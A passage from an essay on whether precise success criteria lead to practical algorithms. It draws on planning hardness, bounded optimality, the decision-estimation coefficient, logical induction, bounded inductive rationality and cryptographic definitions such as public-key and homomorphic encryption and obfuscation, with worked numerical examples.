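Planning can be hard even for an agent that knows exactly how its world works. If the agent can observe only part of the world's current state, its best action may depend on everything it has observed so far. With three actions and two possible observations, a ten-step plan has to give an action for each of 1,023 situations, so there are 3^1,023 possible plans. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Some of those problems are probably much harder than any in NP. Omid Madani and colleagues later proved that when there is no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case. By contrast,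 an agent that can see the whole state can find the best plan in polynomial time.

### Choosing problems that known methods can solve

Theorists often respond to these difficulties by considering fewer hypotheses. Foster and Rakhlin say that for many years, researchers picked a class of models, such as linear ones, designed an algorithm for it and proved a guarantee for that algorithm. Environments with few states, all fully visible, are popular partly because an agent can find the best policy by working backwards from the end.

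Researchers also look for the weakest assumption that makes a fast method possible. In work on linear features, a mild assumption is that the features describe the rewards from an optimal policy, and a much stronger one is that they describe the rewards from every policy. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) makes an intermediate assumption, that the features describe the rewards from a chosen set of policies, and shows that learning can still be computationally hard.

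Whether the limit comes from the algorithm or the problem varies from case to case. With two unmarked doors, it comes entirely from the problem. With linear features, it comes from the problem if a widely believed conjecture is true, and with noisy parity nobody knows. The critics are right that people can guarantee efficient performance only when they have an efficient algorithm, but in many cases no future algorithm would help. Theorists can often learn this from the criterion and the class of environments alone, which is a good reason to state both early.

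There is also a large gap between what theorists can analyse and the methods people use. Deep reinforcement learning relies mainly on policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to increase its reward. According to Foster and Rakhlin, existing guarantees for these methods assume that the training data already cover the relevant states, and little is known about how well the methods explore outside simple settings.

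### The best program for a given machine

Another approach is to include the limits on computing in the criterion. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian defined an agent as bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, on average in the environments it is meant for, as any other program for the same machine. In symbols, the best program l for a machine M and a set of environments E is the one with the highest expected value V(l, M, E).

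The older ideal of perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment, even if no program could work it out in time. A chess program that searches to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but would lose on time first. Bounded optimality compares whole programs, so this one would score badly for running out of time.

Some program always meets the new criterion. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian did not say which one. Their definition is exact, but it provides no practical way to find a program that satisfies it.

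The best program can be identified for a simple task such as sorting mail. A machine reads the postcode on each letter and has to send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. It has a fixed collection of reading procedures, each with a known running time and accuracy. A program is a sequence of these procedures, and when time runs out the machine uses the answer from the most accurate procedure it has finished.

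Suppose a quick procedure takes 2 seconds and is worth 0.5, a slow one takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.9, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds. The quick procedure alone is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 on average, and the slow one alone is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Running the quick one and then the slow one is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.52, so this is the bounded-optimal program. In Russell and Subramanian's tests with 40 simulated neural networks, the best sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single network at six letters a minute, without extra computing power.

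Strict bounded optimality is awkward for general theory, because a slightly different machine may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this weaker criterion if speeding up its machine by some constant factor lets it do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. The comparison uses worst-case performance and only has to hold in sufficiently complex environments. An ordinary algorithm whose running time is within a constant factor of the best possible is a special case.

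Under the weaker criterion, an agent can handle an unknown deadline by running the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, one after another on a machine four times as fast. The first four programs need at most 15 seconds on the original machine, so they finish in less than 4 seconds on the faster one. If the deadline comes between the fourth and eighth seconds, the agent already has an answer at least as good as any program could have produced by then on the original machine. But this method only works if good programs for the fixed deadlines are already known.

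Bounded optimality therefore supports the critics on one point, since even a criterion that fully accounts for computing limits may not help in finding an algorithm. Russell and Subramanian could name the best program for sorting letters because they started with a list of procedures and considered only programs that were sequences of those procedures.

### A measure of difficulty that also gives an algorithm

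The decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster, Kakade and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a better example for supporters of starting with theory. It measures how hard it is to act well in a given class of possible worlds, and its definition does not refer to any particular learning algorithm.

The definition describes a game. An agent has a guess about which world it is in and chooses a probability for each decision. An opponent then chooses the true world. The agent's penalty is its regret in that world, minus a credit for information:

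penalty = expected regret − γ × expected D²

D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the observations in the true world differ from those the guess predicts. The number γ sets how much information is worth relative to reward. The coefficient is the lowest penalty the agent can guarantee against any choice by the opponent, for the least favourable guess.

Suppose the agent guesses that the left arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the right arm with probability 0.5. In the only alternative world, the right arm's probability is 0.7. If the agent always pulls left, it learns nothing, because the left arm is the same in both worlds, and its penalty in the alternative world is 0.1. Suppose instead that γ is 20 and the agent pulls right a tenth of the time. In the alternative world its regret is 0.09, and subtracting 0.084 for the information it gains leaves a penalty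 of about 0.006. If the guess is correct, the penalty is 0.01. Exploring this much reduces the worst penalty from 0.1 to 0.01, and no other choice of probabilities does noticeably better.

Foster and colleagues proved that a version of the coefficient, restricted to worlds similar to the guess, limits how well any algorithm can do. They also turned the game into an algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions. Each round, the agent estimates the world from its data, solves the game for that estimate and draws its decision from the resulting probabilities. Its regret is limited by the larger of T times the coefficient and γ times the difficulty of estimating the world.

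For a game with A arms, the coefficient is roughly A/γ. A higher γ reduces the first quantity, AT/γ, but increases the second. Setting them equal gives a regret of about √(AT × difficulty of estimation), while the lower limit is about √(AT). The same approach gives lower limits for many other problems:

| Problem | Lower limit on regret from the coefficient | Does it match the best possible? |
|---|---|---|
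| A separate arms | √(AT) | Yes |
| Rewards linear in d features | √(dT) | No, the best possible is d√T |
| S states, A actions and episodes of H steps | √(HSAT) | Yes |
| Rewards from perfect play linear in d features, actions with random results | 2^d | Yes |
| The same, but actions with certain results | d | Yes |

The matches in the last column hold only up to logarithmic factors and factors of the episode length. Foster, Golowich and Han later removed most of the remaining gaps with a slightly different form of the coefficient (*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, 2023).

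This theory is connected to methods that people use. SquareCB, an algorithm for choosing between options when each case comes with its own information, can use any ordinary prediction method to estimate the rewards. It then chooses an option less often the further its predicted reward falls below the highest one. Foster and Rakhlin list Uber, Expedia and the payments company Adyen among its users. They say that this way of exploring was far from obvious beforehand, and that research on how much experience a problem requires led to it.

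This is good evidence that a criterion can help people find useful algorithms, but the history is more complicated than a criterion followed by an algorithm. The regret criterion long predates both SquareCB and the coefficient, but SquareCB came before the coefficient, which generalises it and several older methods. Foster and Rakhlin argue that researchers have to study difficulty and solution methods together for problems of this kind. The two are easier to separate in ordinary prediction, where fitting the data as well as possible nearly always works. When an agent's decisions determine what data it gets, the right way to explore depends on the problem.

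### Guarantees when no hypothesis is exactly right

Foster and colleagues assume realizability, which means the true world must be one of those the agent considers. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to imprecise hypotheses, the idea behind Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism. An imprecise hypothesis allows a range of probabilities for the results of each action. The actual probabilities can be anywhere within the range, change every round and depend on what the agent has already done. For instance, a robot might predict precisely how a cup will move when pushed, but have only a broad range of probabilities for what people in the kitchen will do.

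This helps with the earlier problem of arms whose chances drift with the time of day. No hypothesis with fixed chances is true, but the hypothesis that the right arm always pays with probability at least 0.55 may be. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best reward that a true hypothesis guarantees, which here is 0.55 per round. They chose this benchmark because theorists had shown that regret against a more common one, the best policy in hindsight, can grow exponentially with episode length.

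Imprecise hypotheses also make estimation harder. Suppose an arm pays 0.8, and the true hypothesis guarantees only that it pays at least 0.7. An agent that keeps expecting 0.9 never contradicts this hypothesis, but it is always too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy deal with this by simulating a prediction market. For each hypothesis, one bettor profits when the market's odds conflict with it, and a separate pessimist profits when the odds overestimate the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor who kept winning would eventually hold more than that total, which is impossible, so neither kind of error can continue for long. The market idea comes partly from work by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on uncertainty about mathematics.

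The resulting limits are not tight. In one case the upper limit on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower limit as √T, which over a million rounds is about 32,000 compared with 1,000. But the limits are enough to determine when regret can grow more slowly than some power of T below 1. For robust reinforcement learning with a finite number of states, Appel and Kosoy also reduced the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T when the number of episodes is large.

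Their algorithm for this last problem is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve the same growth. The original theory has a similar limitation. Estimation-to-Decisions runs efficiently only if the agent can efficiently both estimate the world and solve the game, and Foster and colleagues mostly left the question of when this is possible to future research.

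The coefficient can therefore make a problem look easy even when nobody knows how to solve it in a reasonable time. The noisy parity game has 2^100 possible secret sets, but its estimation difficulty is the natural logarithm of that number, only about 69. With two arms, the theory allows average regret of about 0.01 over a million rounds, ignoring constants, but an agent that achieved this would have to solve the parity problem. Similarly, the table gives a lower limit of only d for linear features when the result of each action is certain, although no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to play well in such environments unless NP = RP.

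## Whether the criterion or the algorithm came first in logical induction

Appel and Kosoy adapted a prediction market that comes partly from logical induction. Logical induction is an approach to one of the problems on MIRI's list, logical uncertainty, which is how to give probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Researchers had been stating conditions for a good solution since at least 1950, so we can use this history to test whether criteria lead to algorithms.

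Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of π might reasonably say there is a 10 percent chance that it is a 7. This violates the laws of probability, because the digit's value follows from arithmetic, so the probability must be 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it is not. Only a reasoner who already knew every consequence of its beliefs could obey these laws. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

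### Conditions without a method

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) lists 17 desiderata for reasoning about unproved statements, most of them decades old. One is coherence in the limit, which Haim Gaifman formalised in 1964. With unlimited time to think, a reasoner should end up giving probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every contradiction, and its probability that one of two mutually exclusive claims is true should equal the sum of its probabilities for each. This is too weak because it doesn't constrain the reasoner's probabilities at any finite time. For example, a reasoner could, until a slow program finishes, be certain both that the program will output 0 and that it will output 1, and still be coherent in the limit.

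Others wanted probabilities to be roughly coherent while reasoning is still under way. Ian Hacking, for example, proposed in 1967 relaxing the laws of probability until the reasoner has proved that one statement implies another. His proposal does not specify what the probabilities should be before the proof.

Leonard Savage's concern in 1967 was that when a reasoner has no better way to judge a statement, its probability should match how often similar statements are true. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) turned this into an exact test, using a sequence of numbers that begins with 27 and 7,625,597,484,987 and then grows far too fast to write out. A method passes if its probability that the nth number starts with a 1 approaches about 30 percent, the frequency that Benford's law gives for that first digit. The paper includes an algorithm that passes. But a reasoner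 can get the frequencies right on sequences that look random and still fail to notice when one statement contradicts another.

Calibration is also too weak by itself. It requires that about 80 percent of the statements given a probability of 80 percent are true. If too few of them are true, a reasoner can improve its calibration by also giving 80 percent to statements it knows are true.

Some conditions conflict. Gaifman wanted a reasoner to approach certainty about a general claim as it checks more and more cases without finding an exception. No computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues published a way of assigning probabilities that meets Gaifman's condition, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer can even approximate those probabilities.

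The last of the older ideas is the Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that a rational person's odds should never allow one. This condition is far too strong for limited reasoners, because a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against them by knowing just one logical fact that they don't. Hacking, and later Ellery Eells, called for a weaker condition.

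### The criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the Dutch book condition by limiting the bookmaker's computing power. They treat the reasoner's probability for a sentence as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner offers to buy or sell shares in any sentence at the current price. A slow process, such as a theorem prover, keeps adding to a list of proved sentences.

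A trader is a program that produces a rule for each day, stating how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. It is efficiently computable if it writes the rule for day n in time polynomial in n. Its trades must also vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot jump from buying to selling when a price crosses a threshold.

Many sentences will never be proved or refuted, so shares in them never pay out. The definition therefore values a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proof would give the probability that a sentence is provable, whereas valuing shares in plausible worlds makes the probabilities of a sentence and its negation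 add up to 1.

A trader exploits the prices if its net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and all the worlds plausible on those days. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

A trader can profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two sentences is true, but neither can be proved on its own. A trader buys ten shares in one at 20 cents each and ten in the other at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once the proof appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the prices never change, the trader can repeat this forever.

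### Profiting from a pattern

Now suppose that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For any particular input, running the program to the end proves it for that input. Let sentence n be "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", and suppose that, for every n, the price of sentence n on day n is 90 cents.

A trader can exploit this by buying nothing at 95 cents or more, one share at 90 cents or less, and a proportional fraction in between. After buying, it waits for the proof before buying again. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, and it earns 10 cents on each trade, so its profit grows without limit and the prices fail the criterion.

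Raising the price to 94 cents would not be enough. The trader would still buy a fifth of a share each time and earn 1.2 cents, and a trader that starts buying when the price drops below 99 cents would earn more. The criterion requires the price of sentence n on day n to approach $1 as n grows. The reasoner learns the pattern even though it may price each sentence long before that sentence is proved.

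The example also shows how slow this learning may be. If sentence n is proved only on day 10^n, the trader completes its first trade on day 10, its second on day 10^10 and its third on day 10^(10^10). Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a cleverer trader could profit faster, but the criterion includes no deadline for learning.

### The algorithm

The algorithm has to defeat every efficiently computable trader, but it has no test for which programs are efficient. It therefore lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial. If a program takes more steps than its polynomial allows, the algorithm stops it, and it makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list.

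The algorithm also cannot determine which traders would keep their losses within a limit. It therefore runs copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could take a copy's losses beyond its budget in some plausible world. A $5 budget does not affect a trader whose losses would never have reached $5.

The algorithm then combines all the copies into one trader. It multiplies the trades of trader k with a budget of b dollars by 2^(−k−b), so trader 3 with a $2 budget has a weight of 1/32. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2. If any trader on the list could make unlimited profits, the combined trader could too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited.

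Finally, the algorithm uses the combined trader's rule for day n to search for prices at which that trader would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. The trader's total gain therefore stays below $1, so it cannot exploit the prices, and neither can any trader on the list.

Such prices exist because the trades vary continuously with the prices. Suppose the combined trader deals in only one sentence, and at price p it buys 0.6 − p shares, or sells if this number is negative. At a price of 0.6 it makes no trade and gains nothing. With many sentences, suppose each price is raised by the number of shares the trader buys, or lowered by the number it sells, but kept between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, for each sentence, the trader either doesn't trade it, buys it for $1 or sells it for $0,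 and none of these can make money. The algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices that are close enough.

### What follows from the criterion alone

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every logical inductor has many desirable properties, whatever algorithm sets its prices. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would make unlimited profits if the property failed.

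| Property of a logical inductor | How a trader would profit if it failed |
|---|---|
| The price of each sentence settles down | Buy whenever the price is low and sell whenever it is high |
| Prices are coherent in the limit | Wait until a relationship is proved, then buy whatever is too cheap and sell whatever is too expensive |
| Theorems that are easy to list get high prices before they are proved | Buy, and wait for the proof |
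| Sentences that look random get prices equal to how often such sentences are true | Keep buying below that frequency or selling above it |
| No sentence ends up at a price of zero unless it can be refuted | Buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, and so on, for no more than $1 in total |

A logical inductor also learns accurate beliefs about its own prices. One example is a series of sentences, one for each day, each true exactly when its own price that day is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and worth buying, and if it were clearly higher, the sentence would be false and worth selling. So the prices approach 80 cents, and no efficient trader can tell which side of it they will fall on.

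Logical inductors satisfy 12 of the 17 desiderata. They fail Gaifman's condition on general claims, as any computable method that is coherent in the limit must, and they fail two conditions about using computing power well. It is unclear how far they satisfy the remaining two, which concern reasoning from false assumptions and giving new theories credit for explaining old evidence.

### The order of discovery

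Researchers wanted these properties long before they had an algorithm that provided them together. Savage's condition on frequencies and Hacking's weaker Dutch book condition both date from 1967, almost fifty years before logical induction.

Algorithms that each met a single condition came next. In 2012, Demski had a computable method that was coherent in the limit, and the algorithm that passed the Benford test followed in 2015. In April 2016, *Inductive Coherence* and a companion paper on learning from delayed feedback took different approaches to logical uncertainty.

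Nate Soares of MIRI, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, described in 2016 how these two approaches had led to it. Garrabrant had noticed that AIXI fails at reasoning about itself, and saw two abilities that might fix this. One was learning which statements are true while respecting how they can prove or disprove one another. The other was learning from how often similar-looking statements had turned out to be theorems. The obvious algorithm for each ability ruled out the other ability. Soares considered separating the two one of the key insights behind logical induction. He conceded that the results in the two papers were easy to prove once someone had thought to look for them, and that one proof had taken less than a week. Open Philanthropy had judged the work technically unimpressive, but he thought the hard part was recognising the conflict.

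In the finished theory, one criterion provides both abilities, because some traders profit from broken logical relationships and others from wrong frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues say that they designed their algorithm to meet only two of the desiderata, being computable and being immune in practice to Dutch books, and it also met ten others. This is good evidence that a desideratum guided the search for the algorithm.

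The exact criterion covers only traders whose trades vary continuously with prices. Garrabrant and colleagues say they required this so that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem would apply. Without some such restriction, no prices could meet the criterion. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, a trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise profits at every price. So the researchers had to know something about how prices could be set before they could state an achievable criterion. Soares's account and the paper leave open whether the exact criterion or the market algorithm came first, but the continuity requirement suggests that they developed together.

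Work on calibrated forecasting had already produced a similar method for a simpler problem. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent. In 2005 Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer described defensive forecasting, in which the forecaster knows how a gambler's bet will depend on the forecast. If the bet varies continuously with the forecast, there is always a forecast at which the gambler cannot gain. Logical induction sets prices in much the same way, but for many sentences at once, including some that nobody will ever settle. The influences that Garrabrant and colleagues name include Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction and a 2012 learning algorithm by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock that uses a betting market. The central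 step of their algorithm was not entirely new, though its resemblance to defensive forecasting does not show that they borrowed it.

This history supports the theory-first view more than the history of posterior sampling does, because in posterior sampling the algorithm came first. But the researchers learned what the criterion had to achieve partly from algorithms that achieved only half of it. The final algorithm also nearly restates the criterion as a procedure, since it lists all the traders that might exploit the prices and blocks every one. In that respect it resembles sorting a list by trying every arrangement.

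### Slow learning and no decisions

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend logical inductors for practical use. The running time of their algorithm depends on arbitrary choices such as the order of its list of traders, and a trader far down the list has very little influence. With a $1 budget, the hundredth trader would have to earn about 2.5 × 10^30 dollars to add one dollar to the combined trader's profit.

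There is also no general way to calculate how long a logical inductor takes to recognise a theorem. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any threshold below $1, and calculate a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that threshold if the sentence were a theorem. People could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price was at or below any threshold after the day calculated for it. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But no program can decide provability for every sentence in a theory that can describe computer programs, so no program can calculate these waiting times.

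The guarantees therefore concern only the long run, a weakness they share with the criterion that average regret goes to zero. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do, and gives no useful estimates of how much computation particular tasks require. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested trying a practical version with a small collection of fast traders and approximate prices, but left open whether it would work.

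A logical inductor also makes no decisions, not even about what to think about, so nobody can ask it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture. An agent could try to use its probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected reward, but the probabilities may stay wrong for actions the agent never takes. Like AIXI with a dogmatic prior, the agent may avoid an action forever because it wrongly expects disaster. A bet on what that action would do never pays out, so no trader can profit by correcting the mistake. Occasional random actions would solve the problem, but Garrabrant was not satisfied with a theory that requires rational agents to act at random.

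### From beliefs to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) takes the idea of testing many simple strategies and applies it directly to choices. In each of a series of decisions, an agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent learns nothing about the rewards the other options would have given, and the theory does not even assume that there is a fact about this.

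A hypothesis in this theory recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The total reward from these tests must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

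Suppose the agent can either take a sure 0.4 or receive the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. If the agent cannot predict these digits, they average 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 exceeds its promise by an average of 0.01 per test, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it. Other hypotheses promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, which pushes the agent's estimate up to at least 0.5. Since the agent must not overestimate, it also has to earn 0.5 on average, which it can do only by choosing the digit almost every time. If the sure reward were 0.6, the same reasoning would lead the agent to take it.

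These conditions also work in a case where regret does not. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes the sure 0.5 appears to have regret of 0.5 per round, since the other option would have given 1. Alternating between the options reduces its regret to 0.25, but also halves its average reward to 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agent learns to take the sure 0.5 almost every time. This is one answer to the difficulty Demski and Garrabrant raised about agents that are part of their environment. The criterion compares promises with the rewards the agent received, so it doesn't require defining what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

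The proof that the criterion can be met uses an agent that holds an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited amount, so even one that has lost all its money eventually gets another chance. The agent's total overestimation can never exceed the allowances paid out. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The allowances over the first 1,000 rounds then total about 12.3, which limits average overestimation to about 0.012 per round.

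The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is necessary. They also prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, it will earn at least that much on average in the long run. If an option's rewards instead have a known average but are otherwise unpredictable with the available computing power, the agent will earn at least that average in the long run.

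Their last main result concerns two such agents playing a game in which each earns 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and the other player gets nothing. Each agent cares only about its reward in the current round. Standard learning methods end in mutual defection, but two of these agents can learn to cooperate almost every time. This can happen if both test defection in the same rounds, because defecting then earns only 0.3, which discredits hypotheses that predicted more. The theory allows this result but guarantees only that each agent earns at least 0.3 in the long run, the amount it could secure by itself.

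Like logical induction, the theory guarantees good behaviour only eventually. It also leaves out the effects of a choice on later decisions, so it does not cover an agent that has to plan ahead or avoid traps. Logical induction inspired the work, and Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that they could build one of their agents using a logical inductor with added randomness. They leave open whether the theory can help build better real systems.

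## What cryptography and cognitive science show about definitions made in advance

Logical induction is a single case from a small field. Cryptographers have a longer record of defining things before anyone could build them. Kosoy cited their work when Byrnes doubted that a regret bound could rule out failures not listed in it. Cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure if some mathematical assumption holds, and the proof covers every attack the model allows, including attacks nobody has thought of.

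The usual definition of secrecy, semantic security, describes a guessing game. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted version of one picked at random, and guesses which it is. Random guessing is right half the time. A scheme is semantically secure if no attacker whose running time is polynomial in the key length can improve on that by more than a negligible amount. The definition limits the attacker's computing power but not the method of attack.

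To prove that a scheme meets this definition, cryptographers show that a method for breaking it would also solve a problem they believe is hard. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* gives the example of factoring large numbers. If a successful attack would provide a fast way to factor, and no fast way exists, then no attack can succeed.

### Public-key encryption

Two people who wanted to write to each other in secret used to need a shared key, which they had to send by courier or registered mail. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) proposed giving each person a public procedure for encrypting messages and a private one for decrypting them. They set four conditions: the private procedure must undo the public one, both must be easy to run, people must be able to generate matching pairs, and nobody should be able to work out the private procedure,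 or an equivalent, from the public one.

They had no practical scheme that met these conditions, and described the problem as "still largely open". Their example, which they called useless, encrypts a message of n bits by multiplying it by an n × n grid of bits. This takes about n² steps, and an attacker can find the grid that reverses it in about n³. Each message would have to be at least a million bits long to make the attacker's work a million times greater than the user's. A contemporary reviewer quoted in *Some Quotes* was "unconvinced" by their suggestions.

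The same paper did include a method for an easier task, agreeing on a shared key over a public line. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 23 and 5. One person secretly picks 7 and publishes the remainder when 5^7 is divided by 23, which is 17. The other secretly picks 3 and publishes 10, calculated the same way. The first person then raises 10 to the power 7, and the second raises 17 to the power 3. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 14, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper sees 17 and 10 but not the secret 7 and 3. With numbers of 200 bits, each user needs at most 400 multiplications to compute the key, while the best attack Diffie and Hellman knew of needed about 10^30 operations. They had no proof that a faster attack was impossible.

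By April 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had a concrete public-key scheme, now known as RSA. Their paper, *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems*, presents the scheme's novelty in Diffie and Hellman's terms, as the property that publishing the encryption key does not reveal the decryption key. This is good evidence that the definition guided the search. Similarly, in earlier secret work in Britain, James Ellis argued in 1970 that encryption of this kind was possible, and Clifford Cocks described a method in 1973.

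The four conditions led to RSA, but they turned out to be too weak. In its basic form, RSA always encrypts the same message the same way. If an eavesdropper knows that a message to a stockbroker is either "buy" or "sell", they can encrypt both words with the broker's public key and see which result matches. The scheme can therefore satisfy all four conditions and still fail to keep this message secret. Semantic security, a better definition that Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced later, in 1982, excludes such schemes.

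### Computing on encrypted data

Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978), in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, asked whether a computer could work with data it couldn't read. They imagined a loan company that keeps encrypted records on another firm's computer and wants to know the size of its average loan. They required encryption, decryption and the calculations to be efficient, and encrypted data to take up little extra space. They also required that the operations available to the computer not give anyone an efficient way to decrypt the data.

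Rivest and his colleagues proved that some combinations of operations are unsafe. If the computer can encrypt any number and tell which of two encrypted numbers is larger, its operators can work out the size of any encrypted loan under a million dollars in 20 comparisons, by halving the range each time. The group concluded that comparisons could not generally be allowed. They also gave sample schemes, but Rivest said he didn't consider any of them very satisfactory. Brickell and Yacobi broke four of the schemes in *On Privacy Homomorphisms* (1987), and needed only encrypted data to break two of them.

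In 2009, Gentry built the first scheme that allowed any calculation on encrypted data. He later explained the idea using a simpler scheme that he had developed with three colleagues. The key is a secret odd number, such as 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the user picks a small number, even for 0 and odd for 1, and adds a multiple of 101. A 1 might become 3 + 707 = 710, and a 0 might become 2 + 404 = 406. To decrypt, the user divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd. The sum of the two encrypted numbers, 1,116, leaves a remainder of 5, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, matching 1 + 0. Their product, 288,260, leaves a remainder of 6, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, matching 1 × 0. A computer can do the adding and multiplying without knowing the key.

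The small numbers grow with each operation, and once they are too large the user gets wrong answers. Gentry solved this by having the computer run the decryption procedure on the encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a new encryption of the same digit with a smaller number inside. It works only if the scheme can run its own decryption procedure on encrypted data before the numbers grow too large, a condition the 1978 requirements do not include.

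Gentry also had to define the goal in a way that excluded a trivial solution. If the result only has to decrypt to the right answer, the computer can return the encrypted data with a description of the calculation, and leave the user to decrypt the data and do the calculation. He therefore required the result to be no longer, and no slower to decrypt, than a newly encrypted message. His scheme also avoids the 1978 problem with comparisons, because the result of a comparison stays encrypted. The proof by Rivest and colleagues was correct, but it relied on a detail of their definition, which assumed that the computer would see the result.

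For 31 years, researchers knew roughly what they wanted and could tell when a proposal failed, but this did little to help them find a method.

### Hiding how a program works

Diffie and Hellman also imagined a "one-way compiler" that would turn a readable program into one that does the same thing but nobody can understand. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues gave this idea a natural definition, called a virtual black box, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*. It requires that anything a person can efficiently work out from the scrambled program can also be efficiently worked out just by running it on inputs of their choice.

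Barak and colleagues proved that no method can scramble every program so that someone with the code learns no more than someone who can only run it. In a simplified version of their counterexample, a program contains two secret numbers of 100 bits each. If a user enters the first secret, the program returns the second, and it returns 0 for any other number. It also accepts another program as input, runs that program on the first secret, and prints both secrets if the result is the second. Anyone with a copy of this program, however scrambled, can enter the program into itself and read the secrets. Someone who can only run it on a locked computer would have to guess the first secret, with about one chance in 10^30 each time. The proof covers every scrambling method, even one with unlimited computing time, so the researchers did not need an algorithm to learn that the definition was unattainable.

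They then proposed a weaker condition, indistinguishability. If two programs of the same size always give the same results, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled program came from. For example, one program might calculate (x + y)² − (x − y)² and the other 4xy, with padding to make them the same size. With unlimited time, a scrambler can easily meet this condition by replacing every program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that gives the same results. As with sorting by trying every arrangement, the difficulty is finding an efficient method.

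Barak and colleagues were unsure how useful the weaker condition would be, because it guarantees nothing about programs that give different results. But they proved that an efficient method that met the condition would hide essentially as much as any other method could. Other researchers later found many uses for it. Sahai, a co-author of the 2001 paper, said in a talk that more than 100 papers had described them.

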